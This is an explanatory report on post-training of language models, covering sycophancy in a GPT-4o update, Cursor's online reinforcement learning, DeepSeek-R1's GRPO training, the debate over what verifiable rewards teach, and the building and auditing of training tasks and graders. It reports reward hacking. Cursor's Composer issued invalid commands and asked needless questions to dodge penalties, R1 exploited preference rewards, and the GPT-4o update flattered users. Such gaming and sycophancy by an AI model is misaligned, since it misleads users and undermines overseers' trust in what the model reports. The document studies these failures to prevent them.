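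The update generally did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, whether users liked an answer at the time, so it was poorly suited to revealing a flaw in that measure. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the trial was favourable. It later promised that concerns like the testers' could block a release even when the measurements looked good.

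### Training on what users accept

Users also give feedback without rating anything, by keeping or discarding what a model produces. The code editor Cursor trains directly on these choices. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

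In a simplified example from the same post, the developers want the model to show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ exceeds 25%, so the model gets the highest reward by making no suggestion when $p$ is lower. The method needs data from the current model, because users' responses to an old version's suggestions don't show how they would respond to the new one's. Cursor therefore released a new version and collected responses to it every 1.5 to 2 hours.

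The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers' activity stayed the same, they accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Most of the benefit was fewer interruptions, which is useful but doesn't show that the model became better at writing code.

By March 2026, Cursor was applying the method to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version every five hours. In a trial, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Developers usually train such models in simulated settings, but Jackson and colleagues argue that real use is valuable because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

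Composer also learned ways to avoid bad scores. The team at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team fixed this by changing the reward after monitoring revealed the problem.

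Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people trying to finish their work notice when a model fails. This is plausible for code, which soon breaks if it is wrong, but less reassuring for conversation, since the users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic model.

### How far models have replaced raters

Human comparisons are expensive, and Yang and colleagues warn that they may become uninformative as models approach human ability. Models have therefore taken over much of the comparing. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early example from 2022, people wrote a list of principles, and a model used it to revise its own answers and to choose the less harmful of two answers. Those choices were used to train the reward model for harmlessness, while human comparisons still covered helpfulness. Google researchers later compared summarisation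 models trained on AI labels with ones trained on human labels, and raters liked them about equally. Because people judged the models, that result doesn't rule out faults that raters tend to miss.

OpenAI used model judgements in GPT-4's safety training. Its earlier instructions to raters had left some cases unclear, and the models sometimes complied with dangerous requests and sometimes refused harmless ones. An early GPT-4, for example, wouldn't tell a user where to buy cheap cigarettes. To correct this, staff wrote rules for sorting answers into types, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal or an answer with forbidden content. GPT-4 itself then used these rules to classify far more answers than people could have read, and each classification determined an extra reward.

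By 2025 developers could produce the comparisons without human raters, as the Olmo 3 team did. OpenAI still drew on both people and models that year. Its account of the GPT-4o update describes demonstrations written by people or existing models, followed by rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI doesn't say there how many of these judgements came from people.

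Models can also help human raters instead of replacing them. A model can point out possible errors, write tests for a program or argue against another model's answer, while a person makes the final choice. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

People still write the principles that a judge model applies, as well as detailed rubrics in specialist fields. They also examine samples of a model's answers to find problems that no existing test covers. For GPT-4, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk, and OpenAI used some of their findings as training data. This work takes far fewer judgements than ranking answers to 33,000 prompts, but each judgement can affect how a model handles a class of requests.

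## Automatically checked answers in DeepSeek-R1 and the dispute over what they teach

A program can check whether a calculation ends in the right number or whether code passes its tests, though it can't judge a story. Researchers call a score based on such a check a verifiable reward. Training a model on these scores, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), became prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and an experimental version, R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trained both, and *Nature* published a version of the paper the same year.

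### Training R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained text predictor that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It skipped the usual next step, training on demonstrations. The team suspected that imitating people would limit what the model tried, partly because written solutions often leave out the points where the author checks or rethinks a step.

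At each training step, R1-Zero attempted 32 problems, 16 times each. A short instruction asked it to reason and then answer, without prescribing how to reason. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for following the required format. The team avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, and nobody had to grade them by hand.

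The update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If the $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The advantage is positive for attempts that beat the group average and negative for those below it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success gets a stronger push. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict the expected score, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO avoids the expense by using the group average.

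Training then adjusts the model to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $o_i$ is attempt $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the version that generated it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Raising $\rho_i$ increases $J$ for an above-average attempt until $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$, and lowering it increases $J$ for a below-average attempt until $\rho_i$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$. This clipping keeps a single batch from changing the model too much.

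The term $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$ penalizes the model for moving away from a reference version of itself, as a similar term did in InstructGPT's training. But DeepSeek set $\beta$ to just 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty didn't keep R1-Zero close to its starting point.

### Why the difficulty of the problems matters

As in Olmo 3's training, a problem gives a signal only when its group of attempts is mixed, with some right and some wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of a mixed group is

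$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Mixed groups with 16 attempts | Mixed groups with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% |

The figures are the same for problems that the model solves 98% or 99.9% of the time, where failures are rare instead of successes. Using 64 attempts gives more training signal on a hard problem than R1-Zero's 16 did, but takes about four times as much compute. Even then, a problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time usually gives no signal.

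RLVR therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes. Which problems are useful also changes during training. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 0.1% to 2%, groups of 64 attempts go from almost never giving a signal to usually giving one.

### What R1-Zero achieved

R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human contestant's.

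The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Accuracy jumped after 8,200 training steps, when the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Part of the improvement thus came from using more compute for each answer.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at general conversation. To make R1, the team went back to V3-Base and trained it on demonstrations before a first round of reinforcement learning. The team then retrained the model on a much larger set of examples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning, which covered general requests as well as reasoning.

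### What people supplied

| Material | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books | The same |
| Problems | Exam and contest questions, bug reports, science questions and puzzles | The same kinds, plus general requests |
| Answers | Stored answers and software tests | The same kinds, plus verdicts from a model on some answers |
| Example solutions | None after pretraining | A few thousand at first, then about 800,000 examples of all kinds |
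| Preference data | None | 66,000 pairs of answers, ranked by a model |

R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to write long, effective solutions without human-written examples in post-training. But V3-Base had already trained on a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this included many reasoning traces, which gave the model plausible solutions to try. Some web pages in the training data also contained answers from OpenAI's models, so the human feedback OpenAI had collected may have helped indirectly.

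A lot of human work went into the problems themselves. The paper lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest questions, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by programs. The team left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to check them.

People also contributed to the graders. The official tests for 7,655 programming-contest problems weren't public, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new tests. The team checked these against contestants' old submissions, discarding tests that rejected correct programs and keeping those that caught flaws in incorrect ones. Without the submissions, the team would have had a much weaker check on the tests. Faulty graders can harm training because the model learns whatever they reward.

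Training R1 required more direct help. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a model applied that style to more examples, and people checked the results. About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples used later in training were reasoning solutions that the partly trained model had written, filtered for correctness. DeepSeek-V3, the finished assistant built on the same base, produced the preference data by comparing each pair of answers four times, in random order to reduce bias. The team used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking.

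### Giving the base model 256 attempts

Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can bring it out. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds anything beyond that potential.

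They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If $c$ of a model's $n$ recorded attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ include a correct one. A large $k$ reveals abilities that a single attempt usually misses. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

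For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with RLVR-trained versions of the same models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then generally overtook them. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including only one that the starting model had missed.

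When a model makes many attempts at a numerical answer, one could be right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing is a much smaller concern for programs, which have to pass a set of tests.

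They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning can produce this pattern by making a model more consistent on most problems while it stops using some approaches that rarely worked. Raising a problem's success rate from 10% to 60% greatly improves accuracy on one attempt but barely changes the chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If another problem's success rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts drops from 99% to 23%.

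Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, a model of similar size, distilled by training it to imitate R1's solutions, beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

The evidence for a loss of ability is weaker than the evidence for greater consistency. After 150 training steps, the score at 256 attempts had fallen by only 0.8 points, and three of the six training algorithms tested ended slightly above the base model. The comparison also left out R1-Zero, which is far larger than any of the models tested.

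Greater consistency can matter a great deal in practice. A user who gets 256 answers still has to find the right one, which is easy only with a reliable checker. And if a task takes 20 steps that a model can already do, raising its success rate on each step from 80% to 98% raises its chance of completing the task from about 1% to 67%.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, asked whether the rewards have to be correct at all. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. An early version of their paper gives these gains:

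| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 points |
| The required format, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, and without clipping their effects would cancel out on average. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and GRPO applies the limits token by token, as is usual. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, because a 20% increase would take it above 1. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. Clipping therefore restricts increases in probability more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones.

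Shao and colleagues argue that this bias strengthens habits from pretraining. For example, the Qwen mathematics models often write code as part of their reasoning without running it, and spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing such code from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which suggests that the benefit depends on what a model already tends to do.

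Clipping probably matters much less for R1, because DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning, so an attempt's probability could grow elevenfold before the limit applied.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu offer a simpler explanation for some of the gain. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most of them reported scores for the untrained model well below those from standard evaluations. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. Better prompts, sampling settings or answer extraction could have produced much of the apparent gain without training. The 13.8-point gain from rewarding only the format supports this explanation.

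The objection also applies to Yue's experiments, which deliberately gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt. In the training run, one-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in 150 steps, but the untrained model often formatted its answers badly, so some of that rise probably came from learning to format answers.

Another possibility is that Qwen's pretraining text included the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly made arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them, while random or incorrect rewards made training unstable. This is good evidence that correct rewards matter when the model can't recall the answers.

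*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to parts of the network that retrieve memorised answers. But it counts questions as leaked if the model gets them right only after training, which assumes much of what it sets out to show. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. These explanations could all be partly right, since training can strengthen remembered answers, familiar formats and habits of reasoning without teaching any mathematics.

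### Longer training, harder problems and results from 2026

Yue's table suggests that longer training makes the loss at 256 attempts worse. However, the run's 450 steps of 128 problems each covered its 2,000 training problems nearly 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its problems 1.6 times. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising while accuracy on new ones levelled off, so the worsening may come more from repeating a small set of problems than from training for longer.

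*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a growing number of others became unsolvable, which offset the gain. When updates came only from problems with no success in eight attempts, performance at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Updates from easier problems could lower it. A problem can still be solvable after eight failures, because a model that solves it 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 85% of cases.

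These results are a substantial reply to Yue because they show that the choice of problems partly determines whether RLVR narrows or extends what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable sequence of problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only rarely. Losing that ability barely affects accuracy on one attempt, but repeated attempts and a checker help most on these problems.

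The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found the gain within 32 attempts when it applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model. When the model had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly improved accuracy on a single attempt. Plausibly, the worked solutions had already taught the model the methods it would otherwise have discovered through reinforcement learning.

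Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the same numbers. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that accuracy after RLVR rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% within 256 attempts. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That is reasonable for most of the problems, but the rise from 94.5% is the opposite of the loss Yue found. Their stronger evidence comes from simple classifiers they trained to detect planted reasoning errors from the model's internal activity. These worked about equally well at all 13 stages of training they tested, so RLVR apparently hadn't made the model better at recognising mistakes, though the model had improved only slightly overall.

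The dispute is partly about how many attempts to allow. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts even a very poor model would eventually write a correct solution. The term "new ability" is therefore useful only when it is tied to a number of attempts that someone could practically make.

By that standard, RLVR clearly sharpens existing ability, and this explains most of the gains in the small models that researchers have examined closely. The 2026 results show that it can also extend ability, especially with problems at the edge of what the model can do. Some published gains, particularly for Qwen models on familiar tests, didn't depend on the rewards being correct. That last finding doesn't carry over to R1-Zero, which started from a different base model. But R1-Zero's AIME score alone can't show how much of its improvement was new ability,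 because the score measures single attempts.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

In Yue's run, the first 150 training steps added 14.9 points on new problems, and the next 300 added only 3.2. Olmo 3's larger model gained 5.6 points on AIME 2025 from three more weeks of reinforcement learning after its first run. R1-Zero kept improving for thousands of steps, with a late jump when the team allowed longer answers. These runs used different models, problems and tests, so they don't establish a single rate of improvement from further training.

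The number of training steps is also a poor measure of compute. If a model's answers grow from 500 tokens to 5,000, generating them takes at least ten times as much computation per step. The later part of a run like R1-Zero's can therefore use a much larger share of the compute than its share of the steps.

Training on any fixed set of problems probably has diminishing returns, because the model learns nothing from more attempts at a problem it already solves every time. More compute then helps only if developers also add harder problems, written by people or, in some methods, by the model itself.

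Slow grading is another limit. Software engineering tasks took so long to evaluate that Guo and colleagues did relatively little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 improved little over DeepSeek-V3 on such tasks.

### How far the gains transfer beyond mathematics and code

R1's first round of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning, so its scores before and after give some idea of how far the benefits spread.

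| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions in many subjects) | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 39.6 | 44.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval (general conversation) | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 |

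The gains were large on reasoning and exam questions, and small or mixed on following instructions and conversation. The exam gains may not reflect transfer, because the reasoning problems used in training included thousands of multiple-choice science questions. The rise in factual accuracy was largely a recovery, since R1-Zero had scored 30.3 on SimpleQA and R1 scored only 17.8 after training on its initial demonstrations.

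Changes in format can also look like transfer. A model that learns to box its final answers in mathematics may score higher on an unrelated test simply because the grading program can now find its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the gain outside the training subject comes from this. To separate formatting from transfer, researchers need to compare the models' answers as well as their scores.

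A real gain is more likely to transfer if the model has learned a sound method, but a model can reach a correct final answer without one. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) studied two kinds of problem designed to show whether a model had learned a real strategy or a shortcut. In one, the model had to find the largest set of activities that fit into a timetable without overlapping.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether the written reasoning supported the answer and whether the reasoning influenced the answer. On hard MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and both measures improved. On some other tasks, one or both measures fell as accuracy rose. Reasoning seems more likely to improve when the model can't do well without it.

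Training on mathematics doesn't necessarily damage other skills. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, one training setup preserved the base model's scores outside mathematics, while setups based on worked solutions lowered them. But Olmo 3's larger model got worse at general conversation during its longer run of reinforcement learning.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that training on a model's own output works where answers can be checked and degrades where they can't. This is consistent with DeepSeek's approach to writing and similar tasks, which relied on human-checked examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

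R1's largest gains in conversation came only in the second round, when the team added preference rewards. Its AlpacaEval score then rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and its ArenaHard score from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME score rose by less than two points. A model judges both conversation tests, and another model generated the preference data using ArenaHard's prompt format. R1 therefore trained on judgements much like those later used to score it, and human readers might have seen a smaller improvement.

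## Experts who write tasks and grading rules for AI training

DeepSeek could train R1 on exam questions, contest problems and bug reports that already came with answers or tests. Most professional work, such as updating a customer database or advising a patient, has no ready supply of such problems, so developers who want to train models on it pay people to write the tasks and the scoring rules.

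A task consists of an instruction and a grader. The model attempts the task inside a training environment, which determines what actions the model can take and what effects they have. In Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews with 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments. One environment they describe is a copy of Airbnb's website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Another is a copy of Excel, where the model builds a table of revenue by region and a program compares it with a correct one.

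### From a bug report to a graded coding task

Many coding tasks start as ordinary software work. A user of Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, complained that it ignored type hints, the notes that say what kind of value a variable holds. A developer submitted a fix along with new tests. To turn this into a task, a builder takes the code from before the fix and uses the complaint as the instruction and the new tests as the grader. The model never sees the tests, and it succeeds if its fix passes them without breaking anything that worked before.

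Programs can do much of the work of building tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by Kourabi and the industry analyst Dylan Patel (2026), gives the example of SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks. Its makers started with 450,000 code changes from 30,000 projects and kept those that had a clear description, affected more than one file and included tests. A language model worked out how to install each project. A program then ran the tests with and without the developer's fix, and kept the task only if some tests failed without it, all of those passed with it, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original code changes.

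The last check shows that the tests accept the developer's fix, but they could still reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones. For example, the Pyreverse tests load a function called `get_annotation`. The developer chose that name and it doesn't appear in the complaint, so a model that solves the problem but picks another name fails.

Builders also have to look for shortcuts a model could take. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might find the real fix online or in later versions of the code left in the environment. Another interviewee said making a grader robust takes many rounds of testing.

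### From a clinical case to a rubric

Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, writes medical tasks through Mercor, a company that hires experts on behalf of AI developers. Gold reports in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* that Chiao starts from cases in her own practice and writes questions from both the patient's and the doctor's side. A parent might ask, for example, whether a child with a fever needs to see a doctor. She then checks the model's answers for anything misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts consult others in their field and write a rubric for scoring the answers.

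The table shows how a rubric produces a score. The criteria are invented, but the weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Criterion | Weight | Did the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | 1.0 | Yes |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 0.7 | No |
| Explains how to keep the child comfortable | 0.3 | Yes |
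| Doesn't recommend aspirin | 0.9 | Yes |

If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j} = \frac{1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9}{2.9} \approx 0.76$$

A judge model applies the rubric during training, so each criterion has to be clear enough to check on its own, without specialist knowledge. A rubric's author can test it by having several models attempt the task and then reading the highest-scoring answers. If a poor answer scores well, the rubric needs more exact wording or another criterion.

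### Difficulty, price and compute

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to pass a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. If every attempt fails, a second expert can try to solve the task without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible. One interviewee suggested including some tasks that the model can't solve yet, because they may become useful later in training, and dropping tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

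A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. The environment costs extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a faithful copy of a product like Slack costs about $300,000, but one copy can support hundreds of tasks.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should be willing to pay such prices because they spend even more on the compute to train on each task. They write for Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, so they would benefit if developers agreed. They assume that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, that the model makes 64 attempts, and that the developer uses the task in five training runs:

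$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480 \qquad\qquad \$480 \times 5 = \$2{,}400$$

All the inputs are debatable. In August 2025 Erdil and colleagues were seeing about 100,000 tokens per attempt, and they projected a fivefold increase within a year. The $15 is what customers paid to use xAI's Grok 4. It measures the revenue a developer gives up by not selling the compute, which is probably more than the compute costs to supply. Erdil and colleagues attribute the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but R1-Zero made only 16 per problem, and using that number would reduce the total to $600. But 64 attempts is reasonable for tasks that a model passes 2% of the time.

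A $100 task that teaches the model nothing wastes far more than its price, even if training on it costs only $600. That is a good reason to check tasks carefully, but it doesn't show that a $2,000 task teaches more than a $500 one.

### Why grader errors matter most on hard tasks

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as their first concern. Even a grader that is right 99% of the time can be unreliable on a hard task. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts are right, and the grader passes all of these and 1% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, it rewards 200 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so about a third of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

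In general, if a share $p$ of attempts are right and the grader passes a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}$$

| Attempts that are right | Rewarded attempts that are wrong, if the grader passes 1% of wrong ones | If it passes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% |
| 2% | 33% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 91% |

Developers therefore need the most accurate graders exactly where models succeed least often.

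The same errors can hide an impossible task. If a grader passes 1% of wrong attempts at random, about 47% of impossible tasks would meet the requirement of at least one success in 64 attempts. Having a second expert solve the task independently guards against this.

Real errors usually aren't random, so the share of undeserved rewards can grow as training reinforces whatever tricks get past the grader.

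### Two audits of human-built graders

OpenAI audited two public benchmarks whose tasks, like many training tasks, come from real software changes. The Pyreverse task comes from the first, SWE-bench Verified. Its makers had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems in 2024 and kept 500 that seemed sound.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way, as with Pyreverse. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the instruction didn't mention. For example, one original fix solved three problems, and the tests covered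 all three, but the instruction described only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark if all the others are sound. The concentration isn't surprising, because broken tasks and hard tasks both have low pass rates. A builder who selects tasks that models seldom pass will also tend to select broken ones.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter marked 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. After AI agents examined these more closely, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken. Software engineers, five per task, separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that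 about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes an independent audit, puts the share of tasks that are unsolvable as written at 15% to 24%.

Most of these faults cause graders to reject correct work, whereas the table above covers wrong work that passes. Rejecting correct work also raises the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong. In the example with 2% right answers, if the grader also rejected half of the right ones, about half of the rewarded attempts would be wrong. The second audit also found tests that let incomplete fixes through. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%.

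The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed them because the tests were loose, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it remembered the real fix. In the first audit, every model OpenAI tested could reproduce some original fixes or details of the problem descriptions, which is clear evidence of memorization. A training task with these faults would reward guessing and recall over good engineering.

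AI developers may check the tasks they buy more carefully than this. But three engineers had already approved every task in SWE-bench Verified, so one careful review evidently isn't enough.

### Quality control and working conditions

The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that quality control is the main bottleneck, and that managing experts is harder than finding them. A researcher at an AI developer said it is hard to tell whether contractors are doing the work themselves or having a language model do it. Another complained that many copies of websites are too buggy to use for training.

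Experts in narrow fields can also be hard to find. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. He says the supply of top specialists is limited and that rushing the work produces "slop".

Some contractors describe conditions that could easily lead to poor data. A communications specialist who worked on a project for a leading AI developer told bianet, a Turkish news site, that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. She said the scoring rules kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks. Another contractor, at the Russian company Yandex, said his team of 30 lost its work without notice after two years, so the project presumably lost their experience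 too.

Both accounts are anonymous, and neither measures the effect on the data. Still, pay rules like those in the first account penalize contractors who take time to check an answer, and changing rules make it likely that two people will score the same answer differently.

### What rubric rewards add outside mathematics and code

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI compared several ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. They trained it on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. In every row of the table except the first, they used the same reinforcement learning method and changed only what they gave the judge model.

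| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers to imitate, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| The judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A rating based on comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rating guided by a model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| A rating guided by a physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A rating guided by a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

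Giving the judge either a reference answer or a model-written rubric added about 8 points over a rating made with neither. Using the reference answer to write the rubric added about 4 more. The physicians' rubrics were no better than those a model wrote from reference answers, so experts may be able to contribute by writing or approving a good answer instead of listing every criterion. But the table gives no margins of error, and a one-point difference could be chance.

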